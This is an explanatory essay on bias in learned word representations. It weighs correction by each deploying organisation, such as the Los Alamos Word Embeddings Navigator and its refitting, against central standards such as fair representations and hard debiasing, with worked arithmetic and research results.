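# Who should decide what counts as bias in a learned representation: each deploying organisation or one central standard

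## How a learned representation comes to carry bias

Most modern language systems work on learned representations, which are the numbers a trained model uses to stand for a word, image, person or text and which later stages take as input. The simplest kind is the word embedding, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Training a good embedding takes an enormous amount of text, so one organisation usually does the training and many others download the result, along with whatever associations the text contained.

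Suppose a public library, a bank and a recruitment agency all download the same embedding, trained on news articles. The library uses it to suggest search terms, the bank to sort customers' letters by tone, and the agency to match résumés to vacancies. In this embedding, "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he", and some ethnic groups' names lie nearer to unpleasant words than other groups' names do. The agency objects to the first association, which could push men down the list for nursing jobs. The bank's letters rarely contain the word "nurse", but its sorter might rate the same letter as angrier under one name than under another. One of the library's readers is a historian who wants to know how newspapers wrote about nurses in 1990, and who would count the association between "nurse" and "she" as a finding.

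Each organisation could decide which of these associations are bias by inspecting its own copy and correcting what it judges wrong for its own use. This is called deployer-specific correction. The alternative is a central standard, where a developer, regulator or standards body could set one definition of bias and apply it for all users.

### From text to vector

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the training method behind many downloadable embeddings. For each word in the text, a program uses that word's vector to predict the words a few places to either side, then adjusts the vectors to improve the prediction slightly. Formally, training maximises the average of log p(neighbour | word) over every position in the text. The program is given no definitions, but words that appear near the same words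 end up with similar vectors, because similar vectors make similar predictions.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

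In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a public embedding trained on Google News, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as 300 numbers. They ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", and "nurse" came second at the "she" end, behind "homemaker". Simply counting phrases would have suggested the opposite, because "male nurse" appears several times more often than "female nurse". Writers tend not to mention the gender they expect. The embedding can still link "nurse" with "she" because training draws on all of a word's neighbours, and the two words can share many neighbours even where they never appear side by side.

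The association between gender and occupation is easy to find by hand. Powell, Sentz and Klein (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Refinement of Word Embeddings*, searched the Google News embedding for the words nearest to the average of two vectors. For "he" and "nurse", the top result was "doctor", with a similarity of 0.60. For "she" and "nurse", it was "registered nurse", at 0.69.

### From vector to ranking

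The recruitment agency turns each résumé and each job advertisement into a vector, then ranks the résumés by cosine similarity to the advertisement. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the first number represents nursing content and the second represents a lean towards "she" (positive) or "he" (negative). The advertisement is (0.96, 0.28). It does not mention women, but the word "nurse" gives it the 0.28 lean towards "she". Two résumés differ only in the first name. Mary's is (0.98, 0.20) and John's is (0.98, −0.20). Mary scores 0.997 and John 0.885, so Mary ranks higher. For a surgeon's post, where the lean is towards "he", John would rank higher.

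Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and no separate column for gender, and a name has a much weaker effect. But the differences between résumés' scores are also small, so even a weak effect can move a candidate across a cut-off. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that résumés from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from other occupations.

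Their main experiment used three text-embedding models, more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put names associated with Black or White men or women at the top of otherwise identical résumés and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%.

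These preferences did not follow the "nurse" pattern. One model favoured female names for engineering jobs, where about 15% of American workers are women. Wilson and Caliskan read their results as a general default towards White and male names, with little sign of stereotypes about particular jobs. The mechanism linking "nurse" to the shortlist is real, but a recruiter could not use it to predict whom a newer model will favour.

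### Who controls which stage

The path has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone chooses the text to learn from | Developer |
| Representation | Training turns the text into vectors | Developer |
| Adaptation | Further training or adjustment fits the vectors to a task | Usually the deployer |
| Decision | A rule turns scores into outcomes, such as a shortlist | Deployer |

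The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the representation (European law says "provider"), and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own product or decisions. For example, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a recruitment pipeline in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They started from EmbeddingGemma, an open embedding model from Google, trained it further on pairs of jobs and résumés, and ranked candidates by cosine similarity. Google made the choices in the first two rows of the table, and the ManpowerGroup team made those in the last two.

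The people affected, here the applicants, control none of the four. They will seldom know which representation an employer uses, and Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws require audits of hiring systems for discrimination.

A deployer's one control over the developer's stages is its choice of model, which can reverse the direction of a skew. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) called back White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-coded ones. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) favoured Black-coded names by 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap. The test recorded only a final "yes" or "no", so it cannot show whether the skew is in a model's internal representations or comes from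 later training. More generally, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that models acquire biases from their training data and can pass them on to later applications, and that researchers still poorly understand the sources and effects of these biases.

### Measuring a skew in the vectors

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the most common measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. WEAT needs four word lists: two groups of target words, X and Y (say, male names and female names), and two groups of attribute words, A and B (say, career words and family words). For each target word w it computes how much closer w lies to A than to B:

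s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The score then compares the two target groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The score runs from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that X is more strongly associated with A than Y is. A companion test randomly reshuffles the target words to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

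In an embedding trained on a crawl of the web, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with a score of 1.50. European American names were more strongly associated with the same words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were more strongly associated with career over family than female names were (1.81). Powell, Sentz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching AI when to care about gender*, found a similar gender association in edited journalism. They trained four embeddings on *New York Times* articles from successive periods between 1987 and 2006, and the career and family scores were all between 1.48 and 1.68.

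These scores are easy to overinterpret. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the score reflects how cleanly the two groups separate, regardless of how large the gap is. If every male name leaned towards career by the same tiny amount, and every female name towards family, the score would be 2. The score is also relative. The traditional test returns one effect size and one p-value, as *ML-EAT* (2024) points out, so a reader cannot tell whether women's names lean towards family or just lean towards career less than men's do. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites earlier work proving that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

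The word lists matter more than any of this to the question of who decides, because WEAT can detect only associations involving words that someone chose to list. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) observes that an expert based in the United States may never test for caste, in which case an embedding's associations with certain Indian surnames go unnoticed. A low score can mislead for the same reason. *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical developer who trains away the negative associations of 50 listed names. The score falls, but unlisted names probably keep their negative associations.

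### Measuring a skew in the decisions

WEAT cannot show who loses a job. For that, the usual measures compare outcomes between groups, and two of them recur throughout the dispute.

Demographic parity holds when groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) applies this idea to hiring, so that if a third of the résumés come from Chinese candidates, about a third of the selected candidates should be Chinese. Equalised odds holds when error rates are equal across groups among people with the same true outcome. Among qualified applicants, every group then has the same chance of selection, and the same is true among unqualified applicants.

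Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 30 of them qualified. A perfect selector picks exactly the qualified people, so it makes no errors in either group and meets equalised odds. But it selects 50% of A and 30% of B, missing demographic parity by 20 percentage points. If the employer insists on parity and selects 40 from each group, choosing qualified people first, ten qualified applicants from A lose their places and ten unqualified applicants from B gain places. Selection rates then match, but a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in A and a 100% chance in B, which breaks equalised odds.

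Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a procedure is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The perfect selector's ratio is 30 to 50, or 60%, so it would draw scrutiny even though it chooses every qualified person and no one else.

Yashwant and colleagues describe equalised odds as attractive because it does not penalise a selector for a legitimate correlation between group and outcome. But the measure takes the figures of 50 and 30 as given. If "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", the gap between the groups may itself result from past bias, and a selector can meet equalised odds perfectly while repeating that bias.

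### Skew, wrong and poor quality

The word "bias" has so far meant either a skew or a wrong. A skew is a regularity in the vectors, such as "nurse" lying nearer to "she" than to "he". Calling it a wrong is a judgement that the regularity ought not to be there or ought not to affect somebody's prospects. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues separate the two by calling the regularity bias and its harmful cases prejudice. This distinction is useful because a skew can be accurate. Across 50 occupations, the gender lean of the occupation's word vector correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the job who were women, so the lean of "nurse" is partly a fair record of who works as a nurse. On their account, prejudice shows only in its consequences, so no algorithm can identify it from the numbers alone, and someone has to know the society in which the system will run.

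Bolukbasi and colleagues identify bias differently. They separate words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", from all other words, and treat unequal distance to "he" and "she" as a sign of bias in any of the others. "Nurse" therefore shows bias even if its gender association is accurate. This criterion can be applied automatically, and it underlies hard debiasing, a method that removes a gender direction from words meant to be neutral, but someone must first decide which words those are. Philosophical accounts of bias differ similarly over whether it is departure from a standard or harm in a setting.

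Whether a classifier counts as biased can depend on how it is used, even when its scores stay the same. Packer and colleagues describe a film-review classifier whose scores shift with the name of the reviewer. The shift hardly matters to someone choosing a film to watch, but it matters a good deal if an employer uses the classifier's ratings to set actors' pay.

Some faults in an embedding have nothing to do with social groups but still raise the question of who decides. A single vector for "bank" combines the lender and the riverside and represents neither well. This is a nuisance for the bank in the opening example but perhaps harmless to the recruiter. Sparse or uneven text causes similar faults. When Powell and colleagues looked up "science" in the Google News embedding, its ten nearest neighbours included the names of two professors and the phrase "impeach USADA". Anyone repairing that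 vector has to choose which subjects "science" belongs near, and a medical library would choose differently from a physics archive.

Poor data and social bias can also be hard to tell apart. In Wilson and Caliskan's main experiment, the White-associated names were more common in text than the Black-associated ones, roughly in proportion to the American population. When they substituted White-associated names that were as rare as the Black-associated ones, the result reversed, with Black-associated names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White-associated names in 22.2%. An engineer could call the original gap a rare-word problem, while a regulator could call it racial discrimination. The applicants would rank the same either way, but the two descriptions call for different repairs.

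## The case for correction by each organisation

In 2021 Powell, Sentz and Klein of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that each organisation should find and correct the faults in an embedding for itself. They had built a tool that lets a person look through an embedding, pick out words and move their vectors. They wrote that the method has the advantage of "negating the question of who decides what constitutes bias", because each organisation can deal with its own concerns in as much detail as it likes.

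Correction by each organisation lets the library, the bank and the recruitment agency adapt the same downloaded news embedding to their own needs. The agency can bring "nurse" closer to "he", and the bank can work on the names that make its sorter misread a letter. The library can leave both alone, so that its historian still finds what newspapers wrote in 1990. Nobody has to draft a definition of bias that suits all three. Someone inside each organisation still has to decide what counts as bias, so "negating" may be too strong a word for splitting one large question into many small ones.

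### Three reasons

Powell, Sentz and Klein begin their argument with the task, because an embedding does no harm until it is used and its uses differ. In their 2022 account of the tool, they list some ways a digital library might use an embedding, such as suggesting topics for documents, sorting them into categories and offering search terms. A prison library and a biology archive might both use one for all these tasks but want opposite corrections to the vector for "cell".

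Supporters of correction by each organisation also point to the variety of possible biases. Besides the familiar gender and racial biases, an embedding can merge two senses of a word, misplace a rare word, or lean towards a political position. Powell and Sentz (2020), in *Interactive Re-Fitting as a Technique for Improving Word Embeddings*, add that it can favour one scientific theory more than the evidence warrants. Hard debiasing deals only with gender, so it corrects none of these other problems.

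Their remaining reason is that only a person can notice some faults. The similarity score of "impeach USADA" looked like that of any other neighbour of "science", but a reader sees at once that the phrase does not belong. This reason is weaker than it was in 2021, because a current language model shown the same ten neighbours would probably flag the phrase too. But deciding whether "nurse" should lean towards "she" is harder than spotting an absurd neighbour, and the answer depends on the product, so better detection does not settle it.

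Powell and Sentz's own laboratory supplies a good example of why it helps to look locally. They trained an embedding on Los Alamos technical reports from mid-2012 to early 2019, and chose as their first demonstration the supposed distance between "science" and words for women. They then noted that their reports did not in fact show this bias. What the embedding did show was "sociology" and "psychology" lying farthest from the other science words, which Powell and Sentz took to reflect an old perception that these are not hard sciences. A checklist written with newspapers in mind would have sent the laboratory to repair a gender skew it did not have, and would have missed the one its staff noticed. (Whether the second skew is a fault is open to argument. A weapons laboratory may simply write little about sociology.)

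### Search, navigate, visualise, adjust

The tool is a web application called the Word Embeddings Navigator. Powell and colleagues first designed it for exploring how words change over time. They added editing when they found that small embeddings, trained on an institution's own documents, missed relationships obvious to subject experts. They call the editing interactive refitting, and it is the last of four steps.

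The user starts by searching for a word, and the program lists the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that word's vector. The user can also search for the words closest to a pair, for the difference between two vectors, or for the missing term in an analogy.

Each result links to its own list of neighbours, so the user can next follow any entry that looks odd and see what is near it.

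Three kinds of picture help with this. The first flattens the vectors into a two-dimensional map. The second draws flows from the search word to its neighbours and then to their neighbours, with thicker lines for closer words. The third is a network, which is useful for finding clusters because a word that appears in several neighbours' lists is shown once, with several lines running to it.

Then the user selects words and adjusts them. The program overwrites their vectors in the in-memory copy of the embedding, so the next search reflects the change. A before-and-after chart shows how far the selected words have moved relative to each other. If the result looks wrong, the user can adjust them again. The change becomes permanent only when someone saves the embedding to disk.

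Refitting has two forms. In the targeted form, the user names a target and a list of related words, and only one side moves. In one of Powell and colleagues' examples, "mexico" moves towards the names of other countries. In the group form, the user names a set of words and all of them move towards one another. Their descriptions of the targeted form are inconsistent. In one passage the target stays still and the listed words move, but elsewhere only the target moves. This matters in practice because moving "science" towards "she" changes how "science" relates to every word in the embedding, including "physics" and "laboratory", while moving "she" towards "science" changes the pronoun's relations instead.

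### What an adjustment does to the numbers

The arithmetic comes from an earlier method, retrofitting. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, wanted to improve finished embeddings with information from dictionaries and similar databases. If a dictionary lists two words as synonyms, their vectors should be close, but neither should stray far from what the text taught. Faruqui and colleagues wrote this as a quantity to make as small as possible. For one word, with its neighbours held still, the quantity is

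α‖q − q̂‖² + β₁‖q − q₁‖² + β₂‖q − q₂‖² + …

Here q̂ is the word's original vector, q is its new one, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the vectors of the words the dictionary links to it. The weight α sets how strongly the word holds to its original place, and each β sets how strongly a neighbour pulls. The position that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances is the weighted average, so the new vector is

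q = (αq̂ + β₁q₁ + β₂q₂ + …) / (α + β₁ + β₂ + …)

Suppose a word sits at (1, 0) and has two neighbours, at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Faruqui and colleagues set the word's own weight to 1 and divide another 1 equally among its neighbours, which here gives each neighbour 0.5. The top line is then

1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.9)

The weights add up to 2, so the word moves to (0.65, 0.45). Its cosine similarity to the first neighbour rises from 0 to about 0.57, and to the second from 0.60 to about 0.95. With these weights, a word always lands halfway between its old position and the average position of its neighbours.

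Powell, Sentz and Klein kept the formula but replaced the dictionary with a person, who selects the neighbouring words on a screen. A dictionary run is one calculation in which α keeps every word anchored to its original vector. But the Navigator writes each result back into the embedding, so a second adjustment starts from (0.65, 0.45) and moves the word to about (0.48, 0.68), where its similarity to the first neighbour is 0.82. Each repeat halves the original vector's remaining weight, so a user who repeats the adjustment until the list looks right can remove most of what the text contributed.

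The group form is stronger. Powell and Sentz describe it only in words, as a more aggressive version, but we can estimate its effect by applying the same formula to all three words above until their vectors stop changing. They end at (0.72, 0.36), (0.32, 0.76) and (0.56, 0.68). The first two, which began at right angles, now have a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.57 after the targeted form.

On the Google News embedding, refitting raised the similarity between "physics" and "science" from 0.5929 to 0.8663, which narrows the angle between them from about 54 degrees to 30. These figures are similarities, so a higher one means the words are closer, although Powell, Sentz and Klein label them "distance". A score of 0.87 is high for this embedding, where the best match for "she" and "nurse" together reached only 0.69, and it should put "physics" at or near the top of the neighbours of "science".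 Refitting can push irrelevant neighbours such as "impeach USADA" off a top-ten list without changing their vectors, by raising the scores of enough relevant words above theirs.

This demonstrates that the vectors move to where the user chooses, which the formula guarantees. Powell, Sentz and Klein did not test whether any later task that uses the embedding, such as search or classification, improved. Powell and Sentz had expected a notable effect on such tasks, because they tend to depend on which words are close together, but left the test for future work.

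Faruqui and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test, using the dictionary version. The embeddings they adjusted included the same Google News one, and the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Accuracy before | With a paraphrase database | With WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a synonym from four options | 85.3% | +10.7 points | +9.3 points |
| Completing grammatical analogies ("walking" is to "walked" as …) | 73.9% | −2.3 points | −13.6 points |
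| Judging whether a film-review sentence is positive | 81.2% | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

Synonym links from WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary of English, made the embedding much better at finding synonyms and much worse at grammar, so a thesaurus publisher and a language-teaching company would reach opposite verdicts on the same correction. This supports the first of the Los Alamos reasons, at least for quality, since none of these tasks involves social bias. On the sentiment test, about 375,000 links from the paraphrase database raised the score by 0.9 points, or about 16 more correct answers out of 1,821 sentences. A person adjusting a few dozen words should therefore not expect a large average effect on such a task, though the effect could be concentrated in the cases that person cares about.

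### The test on the *New York Times*

Powell and colleagues tested whether refitting reduces a measured bias. They used WEAT to score four embeddings trained on successive periods of the *New York Times*, each on roughly 180 to 240 million words. The version of WEAT they chose measures whether science words are more closely associated with male terms, and arts words with female terms.

They tried two strategies by hand. In the first, they refitted "science" with "she", "her" and "hers". In the second, they searched for "mary", the most common female name in the United States over the past century, and refitted all the names that came up with "science" and "scientist". They then tried both in sequence and, for comparison, ran hard debiasing on the original embeddings.

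| Articles from | Before | Pronouns | Names | Both | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1992–1996 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Every strategy lowered every score. The pronouns lowered them by only about a tenth. The names gave the lowest scores in the first and last periods but left most of the bias in place in the middle two. Hard debiasing was more consistent, with scores between 0.48 and 0.60, compared with 0.34 to 0.89 for the names. Its average was also lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.62 for either the names or the combination.

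The erratic results are a problem for a method promoted for the control it gives users. The same people made the same edit on four embeddings from one newspaper, and it cut the bias score by 54% in one and 14% in another. In the first and last periods, adding the pronoun step produced a higher score than using the names alone, so more editing can make the result worse. Users see the selected words move each time, but cannot tell from that how the overall score will change. Powell and colleagues would like to build bias scores into the tool, but expect that computing them would slow it down.

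The test is also partly circular. Powell and colleagues ran it with WEFE, a software library for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings, which supplies the standard WEAT word lists. Those lists appear in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, the later version of the paper that introduced WEAT. The eight science words include "science", and the eight female terms include "she", "her" and "hers". So if Powell and colleagues used the standard lists, all four words that they moved closer together in the pronoun strategy were words that the test scores, and the test partly measured the change they had just made.

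The names strategy is less independent of the score than it looks. Neither the names nor "scientist" are on the lists, but "science" is, and the score depends only on the listed words. If the search for "mary" returned only names, moving "science" caused the whole fall from 0.74 to 0.34, and the other seven science words, including "physics", "chemistry" and "astronomy", kept exactly the lean they had.

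An invented example shows how one word can change the score so much. Suppose all eight science words lean towards male terms by 0.1 and all eight arts words lean neither way. The score is 2, the maximum. If "science" alone shifts to lean towards female terms by 0.3, the average lean of the science words halves to 0.05. The standard deviation, which the formula divides by, roughly doubles because "science" is now far from the other words. The score drops to about 0.5, although the other seven science words lean as far towards male terms as before.

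Hard debiasing partly shares this problem, because it also starts from gender words, and some of them, such as "brother" and "sister", are on the WEAT lists. But it applies one rule to all the words it treats as neutral, without singling out "science", so a lower score is better evidence that the other science words have moved too. A fairer trial of refitting would have scored words the user had not selected. Before making any changes, Powell and colleagues measured each embedding on mathematics against arts and found scores between 0.84 and 1.10. Repeating that measurement afterwards would have shown whether the correction spread beyond the selected words, but they reported only the science score.

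### Keeping a record

An organisation that edits its own embedding can at least know what it changed. Whenever a user adjusts a word, the Navigator stores the old and new vectors in a database, along with the name of the embedding, a label for the action and the time. The record was only a log at that stage, but Powell and colleagues planned to let users roll a selected vector back to an earlier state.

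Rolling back a change to one word is simple because the old numbers can be copied back, but rolling back a change in a sequence is harder. If someone moves "science" towards "she" on Monday and "laboratory" towards "science" on Tuesday, restoring "science" on Wednesday leaves "laboratory" shifted towards a position that "science" no longer holds. Powell and colleagues say that how to reverse sequences of changes is still to be explored.

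They also considered that several people might work on the same embedding. The stored changes could then be compared, and conflicts settled where two users had moved the same word in different directions. They recommend involving more than one person in any case, because individuals bring their own unconscious stereotypes to the task. The fields they list record what changed and when, but an organisation that expected to defend its choices to a rejected applicant would also want a record of who made each change and why.

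### The argument without the tool

Powell and colleagues say that the Navigator would probably not scale to large embeddings as a production tool, and they intend it mainly for small ones trained on an institution's own documents. A person who inspected one entry a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to get through the 3 million entries in the Google News embedding. Refitting also requires a fixed vector for each word, but most current language models compute a new one for every sentence the word appears in.

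But the argument for local correction does not depend on this method. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents another interactive tool, in which the user chooses among several automatic correction methods, supplies the word lists, watches the vectors move step by step and downloads the corrected result. An organisation that uses it still makes its own decision, but it decides once about a whole concept and leaves thousands of individual adjustments to the program, so the work does not take 25 years.

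The argument does depend on knowledge, and the deployer often knows more. An Indian recruitment agency knows which surnames mark caste and which words occur in its advertisements, so it can ignore most of the 3 million entries. Similarly, Powell and colleagues argue that curators of library collections know their documents well enough to recognise a misleading association, and could act on it if given the means. Powell and colleagues also worry that a correction that suits current political sensibilities could hide ideas that a historical collection exists to preserve. A curator is more likely to notice this than a developer who has never seen the collection.

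Even Bolukbasi and colleagues, who devised hard debiasing, the leading automatic method, accept part of this case. In a passage that Powell and colleagues quote, they call the choice of gender words subjective and say it should ideally be customised to the application. But a deployer who downloads the method with the standard word lists may never customise them.

Specialist vocabularies strengthen the case. A large general embedding works well only if its vocabulary overlaps with that of the documents being analysed, and it may not for technical reports, rare languages or old texts. Organisations with such material often train their own embeddings, which can have peculiarities that no general standard anticipates. The Los Alamos reports were one example. In a more extreme one, Rathore and colleagues, some of whom worked at the payment company Visa, applied their tool to an embedding in which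 each vector stands for a merchant. A standards body could publish a list of gendered words for everyone to test, but it would have trouble publishing an equivalent list of merchants. And when an organisation trains a representation for its own use, it is both developer and deployer, so there is no upstream developer to make the decision instead.

A deployer that relies on the developer's correction gets it when the developer chooses, for the groups the developer thought of, and with the side effects the developer was willing to accept. Some of those side effects can't be undone. Rathore and colleagues report the criticism that methods which remove a concept from the vectors destroy information that people may want, such as the fact that "grandpa" refers to a man. In the invented recruitment example, the nursing advertisement was (0.96, 0.28), where the second number recorded a lean towards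 "she". If the developer sets that number to zero before release, the agency gets the neutral advertisement it wanted, but the historian can't find out whether the number was once 0.28 or −0.28. If the developer releases an uncorrected copy instead, the agency can remove the number for its own use and the historian can still read it.

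## The case for one standard set at the source

If a developer releases an uncorrected embedding, the recruitment agency can remove the gender lean itself, but someone there has to do the work. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), the historian Ben Schmidt considered whether to correct word vectors when distributing them or when using them. He allowed that correcting them at the point of use might be right, but thought that "in most cases no one would do it".

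One team can correct a representation at the source, and everyone who downloads it gets the correction, including people who have never thought about bias. A small agency can download an embedding in an afternoon, but it probably employs nobody who can choose suitable word lists, apply a correction and check how the rankings changed. Changing a file may also be easier than changing its users. One of the inventors of hard debiasing wrote in Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) that gender bias is easier to remove from algorithms than from people.

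A common standard also makes results comparable. If the library, the bank and the agency each edit their own copies, an auditor has to examine three embeddings and learn three ideas of bias, and a fault in one copy may not exist in the others. If all three use the same corrected release, one outside researcher can test it for all of them.

Leaving correction to each organisation also assumes that the organisation wants to correct bias. A lender that wants to turn away a particular group can use interactive refitting to move that group's names towards "default" as easily as a recruiter can move "nurse" towards "he". A central standard protects applicants from this lender only if the lender can't reverse it, so information about group membership has to be removed before the lender receives the data.

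### Regulator, producer and user

A fair representation is an encoding designed so that decisions based on it meet a chosen fairness measure. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) divides the work of making and using one among three parties. A data producer holds the original records and encodes them, a data user makes decisions after seeing only the encoded records, and a data regulator oversees the fairness of those decisions. In the paper's example, these are a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority. The producer acts as the developer, and the user as the deploying organisation.

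Deleting the column for race or sex would not be enough, because other columns can reveal it. In a segregated city, an address can indicate a person's race. The producer therefore also has to alter the rest of the record without making it useless.

Zemel and colleagues proposed the first method for this in 2013. As McNamara and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each person's record with the probabilities that the person belongs to each of several clusters. The clusters must serve three aims: similar people should get similar decisions, groups should get similar outcomes, and a simple classifier should be able to predict what the user wants to know. For the last aim, the producer needs examples of the outcome to be predicted, such as which past borrowers repaid. McNamara and colleagues leave this aim out, so their credit bureau never needs the bank's loan records, and one encoding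 can serve decisions that nobody has planned yet.

Their producer looks for the encoding f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J(f) = average distance between x and f(x) − λ × (error in guessing the group from f(x))

Here x is an original record and f(x) is its encoded version. The first term preserves useful information by penalising encodings that stray far from the original. The second rewards encodings from which the group is hard to predict, and λ sets how much detail the producer will give up for that. In practice, training alternates between two neural networks. One learns to predict the group from the encoded records, and the other adjusts the encoding to make those predictions worse.

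The regulator receives a limit on how unequal the bank's decisions can be. Suppose the best possible guesser, shown only the encoded records, mistakes 40% of men for women and 40% of women for men. Any rule for approving loans is also a crude guesser, if we read each approval as "man" and each refusal as "woman". A rule that approved 70% of men and 40% of women would be wrong about 30% of the men and 40% of the women, or 35% on average. That would beat the best possible guesser, so no such rule can exist. In general,

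gap in approval rates ≤ 1 − 2 × (best guesser's error, averaged over the two groups)

With an average error of 40%, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points. With an average error of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, the gap is zero and the decisions meet demographic parity. The limit applies to every rule the bank could build from the encoded records, including one designed to exclude women.

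Two groups' approval rates can differ by only a small amount and still have a very unequal ratio. If a few encoded records almost certainly belong to men, a bank that approved only those would approve very few men and almost no women. McNamara and colleagues therefore derive a separate limit on the ratio, which depends on the record that most clearly reveals its group. For two groups of equal size, this limit guarantees the four-fifths rule only if no encoded record is more than about 56% likely to come from either group, which is a strict requirement for a file of thousands of people.

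The bank gets a guarantee that the encoded records stay useful to it. If its original rule gave similar people similar decisions, applying that rule to the encoded records raises its prediction error by at most the average distance the encoding moved the records. The bank also gets an estimate of what McNamara and colleagues call the cost of mistrust, which is the loss from dividing the roles instead of having one trusted party see everything and aim for both accuracy and fairness. This cost is zero if the encoding merges only people whom the trusted party would have treated alike.

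Applicants get less assurance, since the regulator's limit protects them only as groups. For individuals, McNamara and colleagues prove only that if a rule treats similar people alike on the original records, some version of that rule will do the same for most pairs of people on the encoded records. The bank does not have to use that version.

They tested the method on census records of 32,561 people, in which 30.8% of the men and 11.1% of the women earned more than $50,000. Raising λ reduced the possible inequality between the sexes and distorted the records more, but it barely worsened predictions of income. The results were similar when they predicted reoffending in 7,214 Florida criminal cases and measured inequality between races.

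This protection depends on two assumptions. The formula requires the error of the best possible guesser, but the producer has only the best one it could train on a limited sample. If the bank can train a better one, the true gap could exceed the certified limit. The formula also assumes that the bank has no other source of information, which is false if a loan officer reads the applicant's name on the form.

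The scheme also leaves open who defines fairness. McNamara and colleagues assign oversight to the regulator and expect the right measure to vary with the problem. Someone has to choose that measure before the producer can certify anything, and the regulator is the obvious candidate. Their limits concern demographic parity and its ratio form, and an encoding that satisfies both can still violate equalised odds.

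### Hard debiasing, step by step

An embedding describes words, not applicants, so a regulator has no approval rates to compare. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked to the geometry of the vectors for a way to remove group information.

The method starts with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten differences. These vary, partly because the words have uses unrelated to gender (a crew can "man" a station), so a program finds the single direction that best accounts for all ten, called the gender direction, g.

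The next step is to list the words that may keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for terms such as "woman" and "brother", went through the results by hand and kept 218 words. A classifier trained on that list then picked out 6,449 gendered entries among the 3 million in the Google News embedding, and the method treats the rest as neutral.

The third step, neutralising, removes the gender part of each neutral word and restores the vector's length to 1:

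new w = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

In an invented embedding, each word has three numbers, the last of which is its gender lean. "Nurse" might be (0.80, 0.48, 0.36). Neutralising sets the last number to zero and scales up the other two, which gives (0.86, 0.51, 0).

The last step, equalising, corrects the unequal similarities that can remain between a neutralised word and the two words of a gendered pair. Suppose "grandmother" is (0.64, 0.48, 0.60), "grandfather" is (0.48, 0.64, −0.60) and "babysit", already neutralised, is (0.80, 0.60, 0). The similarity of "babysit" to "grandmother" is 0.80 and to "grandfather" 0.77, because the grandparents also differ in their first two numbers. Equalising replaces each of those two numbers with the pair's average and makes the third numbers, the gender leans, equal and opposite. This gives (0.56, 0.56, 0.61) and (0.56, 0.56, −0.61), and "babysit"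 now has a similarity of 0.78 to both.

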